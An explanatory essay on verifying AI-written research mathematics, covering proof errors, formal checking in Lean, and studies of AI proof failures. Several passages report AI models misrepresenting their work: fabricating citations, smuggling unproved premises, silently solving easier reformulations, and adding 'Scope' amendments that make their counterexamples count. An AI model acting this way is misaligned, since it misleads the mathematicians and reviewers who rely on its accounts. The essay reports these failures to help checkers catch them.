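# Checking research-level mathematics when there is no answer key

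## What has to be checked and why it is hard

Mathematicians accept a new theorem after others have checked the argument for it. In 2026, AI systems began to produce these arguments faster than people could read them, and checking became the slow part of the work.

An examiner marks a script by comparing it with a reference answer, a solution or final value already known to be right. No such answer exists for an open problem, so a new theorem has to be judged without one. Marking without a reference is less accurate even on problems far easier than research. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 435 AI-written solutions to competition problems out of seven points, then had language models mark the same solutions. OpenAI's o3 differed from the experts' mark by 0.96 points on average when it had a reference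 solution and a marking scheme. Without them it differed by 1.68 points, and its marks were about 0.9 points too generous. Current models are much stronger than o3, but a marker without a reference answer tends to be too generous.

Even a matching final value would not show that the reasoning is correct. Canceling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is the right answer, but the method is invalid. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models got the answer right about 16 percentage points more often than they got the reasoning right. Many research problems also require a proof, so there is no final value to compare.

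### The objects and the tools

A candidate solution is a proof, counterexample or construction whose correctness nobody has yet settled. In an example from *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the problem is to find a number attached to an algebraic object (the asymptotic Hecke algebra of type D₈), and the correct value is 11,504. One AI-written candidate correctly reduces the problem to counting certain subsets called left cells. Its only error is the assumption that there are as many left cells as irreducible representations, which are a different kind of object, and this leads to an answer of 170.

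A construction is an explicit mathematical object offered as all or part of an answer. For example, the construction n = 40 refutes the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, because the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. That factorisation is a certificate, which is data that lets a simple program confirm a claim without repeating the original search.

A written proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. For example, the square of an odd number is odd because an odd number has the form 2k + 1 and its square, 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, has the same form. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) describes the working definition of a proof as a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader.

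A formal proof meets a far stricter standard, which Nesterov traces to David Hilbert in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026). Such a proof is a list of formal statements in which every statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article in that form.

Software makes the strict standard usable. In a proof assistant, an author writes every step in a formal language and a machine checks it. Lean is the one that current mathematics uses most. In Lean, the fact about odd squares takes one line:

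```
theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : Odd (n * n) := h.mul h
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if n is an integer and h is a proof that n is odd, then n × n is odd. The rest is the proof, which applies a theorem (a product of odd numbers is odd) to h and h. That theorem comes from Mathlib, Lean's human-reviewed library of definitions and theorems. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions from 588 contributors. The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof. If the proof after `:=` showed that n + n is even, the kernel would reject it because that fact, though true, is not the statement before `:=`.

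The last term, oracle, means anything that can reliably determine whether a solution is correct. Son and colleagues write it as a function O(Q, C) that returns 1 if candidate C fully solves question Q, and 0 otherwise. A pocket calculator is an oracle for the claim that 1,681 is not prime, but there is usually no oracle for a new written proof.

### Why written proofs resist checking

Mathematicians leave trivial algebra and elementary deductions out of written proofs to keep them readable, as *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) points out. Specialists writing for each other leave out much more. William Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians accept proofs with far more errors and omissions than a working computer program could contain, and put the difference at "a couple of orders of magnitude". De Toffoli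 and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe human proofs as full of tacit assumptions that the community's background knowledge fills in.

A reader who meets the word "clearly" in a proof has to decide whether the missing steps exist. If the claim does not follow from what precedes it, the proof has a gap. Many gaps are harmless. Euclid's first proposition, for example, assumes without proof that two circles intersect, and the result still holds. An error is fatal if it leaves the stated result unproved unless somebody supplies a new idea. Telling a harmless gap from a fatal error can take as much expertise as finding the problem.

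AI-written proofs make this harder, because readers normally take fluent use of technical language as a sign that the writer understands it. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research questions, describes mistakes that no human who knew what the words meant would make. A referee who skims the routine passages and slows down at the hard ones will miss such errors.

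A proof also relies on cited theorems, and the checker has to confirm that each theorem's hypotheses hold where it is used. For example, every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval has a maximum. The function 1/x has no maximum on the numbers greater than 0 and up to 1, because that interval lacks its left endpoint and so is not closed. When a research paper cites a theorem, the equivalent of "closed" may appear in a paragraph of conventions in the cited article, forty pages before the theorem.

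Finally, a proof fails as a whole if one necessary step fails. Suppose it has 200 necessary steps and each is right with probability 0.995, independently of the others. The probability that all are right is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

An author who makes an average of one slip in 200 steps will produce a broken 200-step proof nearly two times out of three. For the whole proof to have a 0.95 probability of being right, each step would need a probability of about 0.9997, or one slip in roughly 3,900 steps.

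Treating errors as independent is a simplification that strongly affects the result. Errors tend to come in groups, since an author who misremembers a definition will misuse it wherever it appears. With the same 0.995 per step, the chance that all 200 steps hold could be as high as 0.995 (if errors only ever struck all the steps at once) or as low as zero (if every proof contained exactly one error). Most steps are also routine, and a handful carry nearly all the risk. A theorem can still be true when its proof is broken, and Thomas Hales, in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), calls incorrect proofs of correct statements too abundant to catalogue. The figure of 0.37 therefore shows how fast a small error rate compounds, but it doesn't estimate how much published mathematics is sound.

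In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) asks how mathematics can be reliable if a correct proof is one that has a formal counterpart and formal proofs are so fragile. Avigad looks for the answer in mathematicians' habits. They split an argument into lemmas that a reader can test separately, try general claims on examples, and reach important facts by more than one route. A candidate solution with none of these features, such as an unbroken sixty-page calculation, is much harder to check.

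### Is checking easier than finding?

Checking a solution is usually said to be easier than finding one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that a solver has to search among possible approaches, while a checker examines one concrete attempt. For example, someone who tests whether n² + n + 41 is always prime by trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gets forty primes before the formula fails at n = 40. Someone checking that counterexample needs only one multiplication, 41 × 41 = 1681.

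The remark holds for formal proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) says this is because formal proofs are unambiguous and because they are modular, so a program can check each piece separately. In *Test "mathlib"* on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, Lean's official kernel rechecks all of Mathlib in 33.7 minutes, and the fastest checker takes 63 seconds.

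Most written proofs skip steps, and the checker has to find the missing arguments. Checking a proof can therefore require some of the same work as finding one, depending on how much the author left out. At the extreme, a "proof" of a famous conjecture that consists of the words "this follows by standard methods" is as hard to check as the conjecture is to prove. The survey *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) reported mixed results from language models that checked written proofs, and left open whether such checking could ever be rigorous. Models have improved a great deal since then, but even a stronger model has to reconstruct the omitted steps.

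Nie and colleagues see a similar difference within checking itself. Finding an error requires searching the entire solution, whereas judging an error that someone else has pointed out only requires deciding whether the objection is valid and whether it matters.

Formalisation, which means writing a statement or proof in the language of a proof assistant, has often taken people months or years. AI has cut this time sharply. *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, in Scientific American, reports that the company Math, Inc. gave its system Gauss only the paper on how to pack spheres most densely in 24 dimensions, and Gauss produced about 120,000 lines of code in the proof assistant Lean. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the AI model Claude, posted four written pages on the Riemann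 hypothesis on 20 November 2026 and published a formal proof of 17 million lines of Lean the same day. The theorem rests on the Lean proof. The four pages are a separate text, and anyone who wants to rely on their wording has to check it by reading them.

People also have to read the formal statements, because Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement somebody intended, as the Lean Language Reference explains in *Validating a Lean Proof*. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much there was to read in ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The statements that experts have to read came to 55.6 kilobytes, compared with 20.6 megabytes of proofs that the kernel checks. Reading the statements is a much smaller job than checking the proofs, but it still requires a specialist.

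### Two ways for a check to go wrong

Short of an oracle, every check makes mistakes, and they come in two kinds. The false pass rate is the share of invalid solutions that a check accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of valid solutions that it refuses. (Nie and colleagues call the second the false negative rate, and instead of the first they report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false pass rate.)

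A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between rejecting valid solutions and passing invalid ones. It misleads badly when valid solutions are rare, as they usually are on hard problems. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate solutions are valid. A check that rejects everything is 98% accurate. A check that wrongly rejects 5% of valid solutions and wrongly passes 10% of invalid ones is only about 90% accurate, even though it finds 19 of the 20 valid solutions.

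| | Valid solutions kept (of 20) | Invalid solutions passed (of 980) | Correct verdicts (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 980 |
| 5% false rejections, 10% false passes | 19 | 98 | 901 |

The useless check is more accurate than the useful one, 98% to 90%. With the useful check, experts receive 117 candidate solutions, 19 of them valid, so they read about six papers for each valid solution.

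False rejections can be common, and they are easy to overlook because people rarely read what a filter has rejected. *LeanSide* (2026) evaluates a system that translates proofs from ordinary language into Lean code. Of 56 proofs that experts judged fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, a false rejection rate of about 27%. A rejection from such a system is a reason to recheck both the proof and its translation before discarding the result.

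### The questions a checker must answer

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests language models on randomly sampled conjectures, rightly instructs proof reviewers to treat the derivation as untrusted and never to repair a substantive gap silently. In practice, reviewers have to answer four questions.

- Is it the right statement? A flawless proof of a weaker or slightly different claim leaves the problem open.
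- Does each step hold? The usual places to look are hidden assumptions, missing cases, and circular reasoning, where the argument uses the very thing it sets out to prove.
- Do the cited results apply? Every hypothesis of a borrowed theorem has to be true in the new setting, and its conclusion has to be strong enough for the use the proof makes of it.
- Is it new? Novelty has no bearing on whether a proof is correct, but the search is worth making early: if someone has already solved the problem, the checker has a reference answer after all.

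## How a convincing proof turns out to be wrong

Wrong proofs tend to go wrong in a few recurring ways, and a checker who knows them can look for each one.

### Kinds of error

In the simplest case, a convincing proof relies on a false lemma. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy of Sciences that he had proved Fermat's last theorem. His argument used numbers built from complex roots of 1 and assumed that they factor into primes in only one way, as whole numbers do. Joseph Liouville questioned this assumption at the same meeting, and Ernst Kummer had already shown that it fails for some of the number systems the proof needed. It also fails in a simpler system, the numbers a + b√−5 with a and b integers, where 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of those four factors splits any further.

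AI systems can also pick up false lemmas by losing track of context. *Viva La Vida* (2026) examines a system in which several models search for proofs and share a library of lemmas. The system extracted lemmas from reviews of rejected proofs as well as from the proofs. But reviewers often refute an argument by assuming its premise and deriving something absurd, such as p = 3/7, which can be mistaken for a proven result once it is separated from the premise. Of the 93 lemmas that entered the library during the runs, 24 came from reviews. Not all 24 are false, but 174 of the library's 1,469 answers to provers cited at least one of them.

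A proof can also fail because it applies a true theorem whose hypotheses don't hold. *ProofLoom* (2026), a project that translates the theory of optimisation algorithms into Lean, found such a case in the published analysis of the MARS algorithm. The algorithm shortens a vector whenever its length exceeds 1, but the proof applies a lemma about the unshortened vector. The two vectors are the same only if the length never exceeds 1, so the corrected theorem has to state that condition.

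A proof may cite a result that does not exist. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes AI-written answers to a topology question that attribute nonexistent lemmas to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel. A proof may also cite a real paper that doesn't contain the claimed statement, or contains it only with an extra hypothesis. A checker can catch the first error by searching for the cited source, but has to read the source to catch the second.

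The cases a proof misses are often degenerate ones that its author never considered. *KAPPA* (2026), which checks statistics papers with Lean and language models, examined a paper whose definitions require a random variable X to be positive with probability 1. Three of the paper's results omit this condition, and all three fail when X is always 0. The journal version restores the condition in two of them.

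Circular reasoning can be hidden in a claim that something is impossible. One question that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee studied was whether certain test vectors can be chosen to keep an integral finite. An AI answered no, but the correct answer is yes. Its argument assumed that no choice of vectors could cancel a denominator, which was the point in question. Circular reasoning is harder to see when it involves several lemmas, such as when the first depends on the second, the second on the third, and the third on the first.

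Sometimes the hard step is missing. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an AI system that writes proofs, reports that language models explain well-known lemmas at length and then skip the hard part with "clearly, X holds". If a proof has two pages on a textbook fact and one line on the new idea, that line deserves suspicion.

A proof can also contain a wrong sign, constant or index. The error may be one character long, and the algebra after it can be flawless. Whether it matters depends on what the later steps need.

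### Slips, gaps and fatal errors

*Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (2026) lists several one-character mistakes in a single proof. One displayed line has a "greater than" sign where the argument needs "less than or equal to". Elsewhere the text names two polynomials as P₁ and P₂, but the accompanying program constructs P₁ and P₃. The surrounding formulas leave only one possible reading, so a checker can correct these slips and read on.

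A gap takes more work to repair, though often not much. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes AI audits of 50 papers from one of the most selective journals in the field. In seven of the papers, the theorem as stated was false because an assumption was missing. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and adding a few words repairs those theorems.

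*ProofLoom* found 28 discrepancies in 22 of the 33 pieces of theory it examined, most of which came from a 2020 textbook. They include wrong formulas, gaps in proofs, and algorithms that differ from the ones analysed. Some required adding a missing implication or correcting a statement, and for others the audit produced a counterexample. Published mathematics apparently contains many errors that careful readers tolerate.

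A checker can test whether an error is fatal by replacing the false step with the strongest true statement available and rereading everything that depends on it. If the conclusion still follows, the error was a gap. If it doesn't, and no known argument repairs the proof, the theorem is unproved. This test takes longer than finding the error and is easy to get wrong. Authors tend to call a fatal error a gap, and a critic in a hurry may call a gap fatal.

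The reported error also has to be in the manuscript. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes a review of proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026. The reviewer objected that a condition in one lemma was the wrong way round. In the typeset manuscript, a bar over one symbol shows that the condition bounds the probability of failure, but the reviewer had worked from an altered version of the formula. The objection was plausible for that version and could even have supported a counterexample to it. The reviewer withdrew the objection after looking at the original page.

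### One wrong sign

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI warned in the repository's introduction, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

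Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a single sign error, which was found in less than a day. The manuscripts were about the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in geometry. It concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. Certain features of such a shape, called Hodge classes, can be identified using calculus, and the conjecture is that every Hodge class comes from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. A class that does is called algebraic. One of the withdrawn manuscripts, "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", is about a particular family of these classes on certain eight-dimensional shapes.

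The argument needed a certain count to be zero. The model calculated it using +1 for a sign that is −1 under the paper's convention, and with the correct sign the count is not zero. As a simplified example, 5 − 5s is 0 when s is +1 and 10 when s is −1. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, so all three failed.

The paper contained both the convention and the wrong sign, so a reader could catch this error without outside knowledge, but had to remember the convention and apply it at the right place. In a Lean proof, the convention would be part of a definition, and the kernel would reject a step that contradicted it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London points out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

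*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of papers with a complete Lean proof at 42%. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with some Lean code, though some of those files omit the paper's main theorem. For papers without a formal proof of the main result, the evidence is still the written argument.

OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. According to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, the revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated one outdated citation. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal in frontier mathematics, and the missing assumptions in the *Annals* papers suggest they are right.

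Of the 722 manuscripts, three (0.4%) were withdrawn and 17 (2.4%) were affected in total. These figures count only the problems that people found and OpenAI acted on within days, when hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the papers closely, so they are not error rates. An AI verifier (a language model asked to judge whether a written solution is correct) has also found errors in 11 OpenAI preprints.

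The way the three papers failed suggests that a checker facing a batch of linked papers does best to start with the results used in the most other proofs. Leech and colleagues note that the release's 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem (here, that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions) depends on two other new results from the same release. If either were wrong, the proof would fail, however carefully someone had checked its 62 pages.

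The withdrawals don't make the three statements about Hodge classes false. Someone may still prove them, perhaps with most of the same argument.

### How often language models make each error

Two studies from 2026 classified the ways language models fail at research-level proofs. Their categories are useful, but neither study can show how common each failure is in current models.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee began with First Proof's ten research questions. The mathematicians who set the questions had written reports on how AI answers went wrong, and four patterns emerged from these reports:

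- Citation fabrication: the model invents a paper, a lemma or an attribution.
- Premise smuggling: the model asserts a substantial claim as background knowledge, with neither a proof nor a source.
- Silent reformulation: the model solves an easier, related problem and presents it as the one asked. In one case it replaced the polynomials in the question with a better-known kind.
- Local-to-global gaps: each piece of the argument is right, but the model never checks that the pieces fit together. In a question about smoothing a surface with corners, a model correctly smoothed the surface near each corner and did not check that the separate adjustments agreed where they overlapped.

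The study then tested for the first two patterns. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight proofs for three of the questions, and none was correct. One tool extracted every citation and searched for a matching paper. A second tool searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "clearly", then asked a language model whether each sentence it found contained an unsupported claim that the proof needed. The study's author had looked for such claims by hand before running the second tool.

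| Question | Proofs | Citations extracted | Citations not matched | Proofs with a smuggled premise | Of these, found by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic analysis | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Representation theory | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Algebraic topology | 3 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 22 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

All eight proofs relied on a premise they did not justify, and none contained a citation confirmed to be fabricated. The clearest example comes from the stochastic analysis question, which asks whether a probability measure from quantum field theory and a shifted copy of it agree about which events have probability zero. They do not. In one proof, the model claimed that the measure agrees in this sense with a much simpler Gaussian measure and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions, but everything the model deduced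 from it was validly deduced.

The eight-out-of-eight result comes from a very small sample and a single manual audit. The three questions were chosen because they were known examples of these two patterns, and the model was weaker than the ones First Proof had tested. The four categories are better supported, since they come from experts' reports on their own questions.

An and colleagues gathered their evidence less formally, by running the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI on research problems before and during the development of their own system. They describe seven failure modes. Three are visible in the finished proof: faulty citations, effort spent on easy steps instead of the hard one, and changes to the problem, such as a stronger assumption or a restricted domain. The other four arise from how people set up the models:

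- The same model, or the same session, writes the proof and checks it, and so tends to accept its own reasoning.
- The model abandons its plan at the first difficulty and starts another.
- A single checker has to examine everything at once and misses important errors.
- The whole system relies on one model and inherits its blind spots.

*QED* gives no count for any of the seven. The closest it comes is reporting that, without a separate citation check, a "high percentage" of citations by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 had something wrong with them.

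The other study confirmed no fabrications at all, but both findings could be true of the same set of proofs because the studies looked for different things. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's tool accepted a citation if an author's surname or half the words of the title matched a real paper. It even accepted a reference to "J. H. Ravenel", whose initials are D. C. An and colleagues also counted citations to real sources that don't contain the claimed statement. A checker who only confirms that each reference exists will miss those errors.

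### Why polish misleads

Experienced referees look for signs of trouble, such as undefined notation, a misused term or a vague paragraph where the argument should be most precise. Language models have learned from an enormous number of papers how mathematicians write, and they can write a false step in the same form as a sound one.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of wrong papers by people look careless, compared with 10% of correct ones. A careful style then raises the odds that a paper is correct by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Now suppose that 2% of a model's wrong papers and 2% of its correct ones look careless. The factor is 0.98/0.98, or 1, so a careful style is no evidence that the paper is correct. A referee who still treats it as a good sign will be too confident in the model's careful-looking papers.

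The tool that searched for the tell-tale phrases "clearly" and "well-known" missed half of the flawed proofs in Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's sample. In one of those it missed, the model applied a standard integral formula to an integral with an additional twist. The formula doesn't cover that twist, which was the whole point of the question. The sentence applying the formula looks correct, so to find the error a reader has to know the formula's hypotheses and compare them with the problem. Surface signs used to help referees decide where to do this slow work.

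### Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem

People made the same kinds of mistake long before language models did. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. The English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

Kempe reduced each map to a smaller one. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He set that region aside, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and then put the region back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. Otherwise he had to recolour part of the map to free one.

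Suppose first that the region set aside has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. Consider the paths from the red neighbour that pass only through red and blue regions. If none reaches the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue in every region on these paths turns the red neighbour blue and frees red. If one does reach the blue neighbour, that path and the region set aside form a closed ring that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping green and yellow on the green neighbour's side of the ring then frees green, because the yellow neighbour keeps its colour. This part of the proof is correct, and such paths are now called Kempe chains.

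The trouble comes with five neighbours. Suppose their colours in order are red, green, blue, green and yellow. If no red-blue chain joins the red neighbour to the blue one, or no blue-yellow chain joins the blue neighbour to the yellow one, a single swap frees a colour as before. If both chains exist, Kempe made two swaps:

1. The red-blue chain cuts off the first green neighbour from the yellow one, so swap green and yellow around that green neighbour. It turns yellow.
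2. The blue-yellow chain cuts off the second green neighbour from the red one, so swap green and red around that green neighbour. It turns red.

Now no neighbour is green, and green is free for the region set aside.

Either swap works on its own. But the two chains can cross at a blue region, and then the first swap may turn some of the yellow regions in the second chain green. The second chain then no longer blocks the second swap, which can spread to the red neighbour and turn it green, so green is no longer free. In 1890, Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's method fails in this way. The error is a local-to-global gap, like the one in the AI-written proof about smoothing corners.

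Heawood could salvage only a weaker theorem from Kempe's proof, that five colours are enough. Nobody proved the four-colour theorem until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken did so with the help of a computer. Most of Kempe's method was sound, and their proof still used his chains.

### Voevodsky's published errors

The 2014 essay *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, by Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, describes two errors in work far more technical than the one short paper Kempe's contemporaries had to check.

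A paper that Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93 became part of the foundations of motivic cohomology, a new theory in algebraic geometry. Groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own research. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications. The corrected argument appeared in 2006.

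Voevodsky's explanation was that hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and "looks similar to arguments known to be correct". Language models now write arguments that closely fit this description, except that readers trust them because of the prose rather than the author's reputation.

The second error lasted longer. Around 1990, Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem that algebraic structures called strict ∞-groupoids can represent every space up to continuous deformation. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem could not be true. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Simpson could not identify the faulty step in their proof, so other mathematicians couldn't tell which paper was wrong. They stopped using the theorem, but nobody pressed the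 authors to resolve the question. Simpson was right, but Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

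## Making sure the right statement was proved

The proofs by Lamé, Kempe and Voevodsky each contain a false step, but even a proof with no false steps can prove the wrong statement. The statement is worth checking first, because comparing what was proved with what was asked is usually far quicker than reading a research proof.

Such mismatches are common. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini models, on the 700 problems then marked "open" on Thomas Bloom's website of questions posed by Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 212 answers passed Aletheia's own checks. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them.

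| Verdict | Answers | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Someone who checked only the reasoning would have counted 63 solved problems instead of 13. To avoid this, a checker restates the claim in full, tries trivial and extreme cases, compares the claim with what the source meant, and searches for an existing solution.

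### Restating the claim

Restating a claim means writing out every hypothesis and quantifier ("for all", "there exists"), including those the source leaves to the reader. For example, Ben Green's list of open problems includes this question: if A and B are sets of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members, must some number in A plus some number in B be composite?

The restatement has to specify which N the question is about. Green means all sufficiently large N. If the restatement covers every N, the case N = 1 answers it immediately, because A and B can only be {1} and their only sum, 2, is prime. The first version in Google DeepMind's open collection of research problems stated in Lean covered every N from 1 upwards. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection, lists this among the errors that contributors have fixed.

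Other cases worth trying are 0, the empty set, a constant function, a graph with one vertex, and a group with one element. If one of them refutes the claim, either the conjecture is false or its wording is too loose. Excluding that case and trying again helps to tell which. Excluding small N leaves Green's question as hard as it was. But the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime is still false after excluding n = 40, because n = 41 gives 1,763 = 41 × 43.

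The checker restates the theorem that the candidate solution proves, then compares it with the question line by line. An extra hypothesis in the solution, or a "there exists" where the question has "for all", means the solution answers a different question.

### What the source meant

Most of the 50 misdirected answers in the Erdős study came from ambiguous terms. Aletheia had not received the definitions on Bloom's site, so it often used another legitimate meaning. "Convolution", for example, can mean a sum over pairs of numbers that add up to n or over pairs that multiply to n.

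The choice of definition can determine whether a statement is true. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI agent disproved part of Erdős problem 741 when "density" meant exact density, but proved it when the word meant upper density. The version for lower density is still open.

Sometimes the source itself is wrong. Problem 75 asks about graphs that need uncountably many colours to give connected vertices different colours. Aletheia correctly answered the question as worded on Bloom's site, which had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then told Feng and colleagues that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper. He had stated it correctly in a joint paper of 1982 and in another paper of 1995. A checker who compares a problem with only one source can miss such an error.

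Recent conjectures have the same problem. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* uses OpenConjecture, a dataset of conjectures from preprints posted since February 2026. The researchers sampled 200 papers at random, took one conjecture from each, and gave OpenAI's models up to three attempts at it. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Another instance of the same model reviewed each proposal and passed 84% of them. No experts reviewed them, so the share that is correct is unknown.

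Some of the counterexamples were suspiciously simple. The models refuted one conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, and some in combinatorics with the cycle or the complete graph on five vertices. One model called a single-vertex graph a "literal counterexample". Other answers had a paragraph headed "Scope", which often listed amendments to the conjecture that would exclude the counterexample. This happened even though the models were told to interpret each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended, so such an instruction does not solve the problem.

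A small counterexample can still be a real one. The cycle on five vertices, for example, is an ordinary graph, so a conjecture about all graphs has to hold for it. To separate such cases from technicalities, the researchers read the counterexamples, then asked a new instance of the model that had produced each one to assume the counterexample was correct and say whether the conjecture's authors had plausibly excluded the case without saying so. By this test, imprecise wording accounted for a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two attempts. In one review, the model concluded that the counterexample exploited "a missing projectivity/properness hypothesis", a condition from geometry that the conjecture should have included.

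These verdicts are a model's guesses about what the people who posed the conjecture meant. Those people are more likely to know, and a checker can ask them. Their paper may also explain what they meant, though not necessarily near the conjecture. The researchers tried using a model to extract the context each conjecture needed, but a reviewing model often found the extract insufficient. Authors state some assumptions in the introduction and omit others that specialists already know.

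### Searching for an earlier solution

A problem listed as open may already have a published solution. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke (2025) report published solutions to ten Erdős problems that Bloom's site did not mark as solved. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* quotes similar warnings from Tao, a mathematician who keeps a public record of AI work on these problems. Mathematicians have never seriously studied many of the easier Erdős problems, so a problem can stay open for 50 years without anyone trying hard to solve it.

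Nine of Aletheia's 13 successes turned out to have earlier solutions. In five cases the agent found the solution in the literature, and in four it produced its own argument before people discovered an older one. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as the team, outside experts and then the public found earlier work. None of the reductions came from a mathematical error.

Several of the earlier solutions were in places where a search for the problem's name would not find them:

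- A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and the paper's authors seem not to have known it.
- Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

The checker also has to search the literature for the objects in the proof, for its main lemma, and for more general theorems that would include the result as a special case. Models can help, but they miss results too. OpenConjecture used two rounds of model screening to remove conjectures that had been settled. Even so, nine of the solvers' proofs were for conjectures that a revised or later preprint had settled. Three of the nine contained an independent argument.

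A thorough search for earlier solutions takes a long time. Feng and colleagues spent the most time establishing whether correct answers were new and addressed the intended question. It makes sense to do a quick search before reading the proof and a thorough one only if the proof passes checking. Even then, a checker can report only that they found no earlier solution. Feng and colleagues call their count of new results an upper bound.

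A new solution may not contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, and that experts need time to tell whether a solution contains more than that. Copying is even harder to rule out. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's logs to check whether it had taken its four rediscovered solutions from the literature. They found no sign that it had, but the logs can't show what the model absorbed in training.

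### Stating the problem in Lean

A statement in Lean has only one meaning, but it may not be the intended one. Kevin Buzzard gives an example on Xena, his blog, that is equivalent to this one:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In words, if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides are 0. Lean still accepts the definition, because a definition can express a false statement. Fermat's last theorem also requires a, b and c to be positive.

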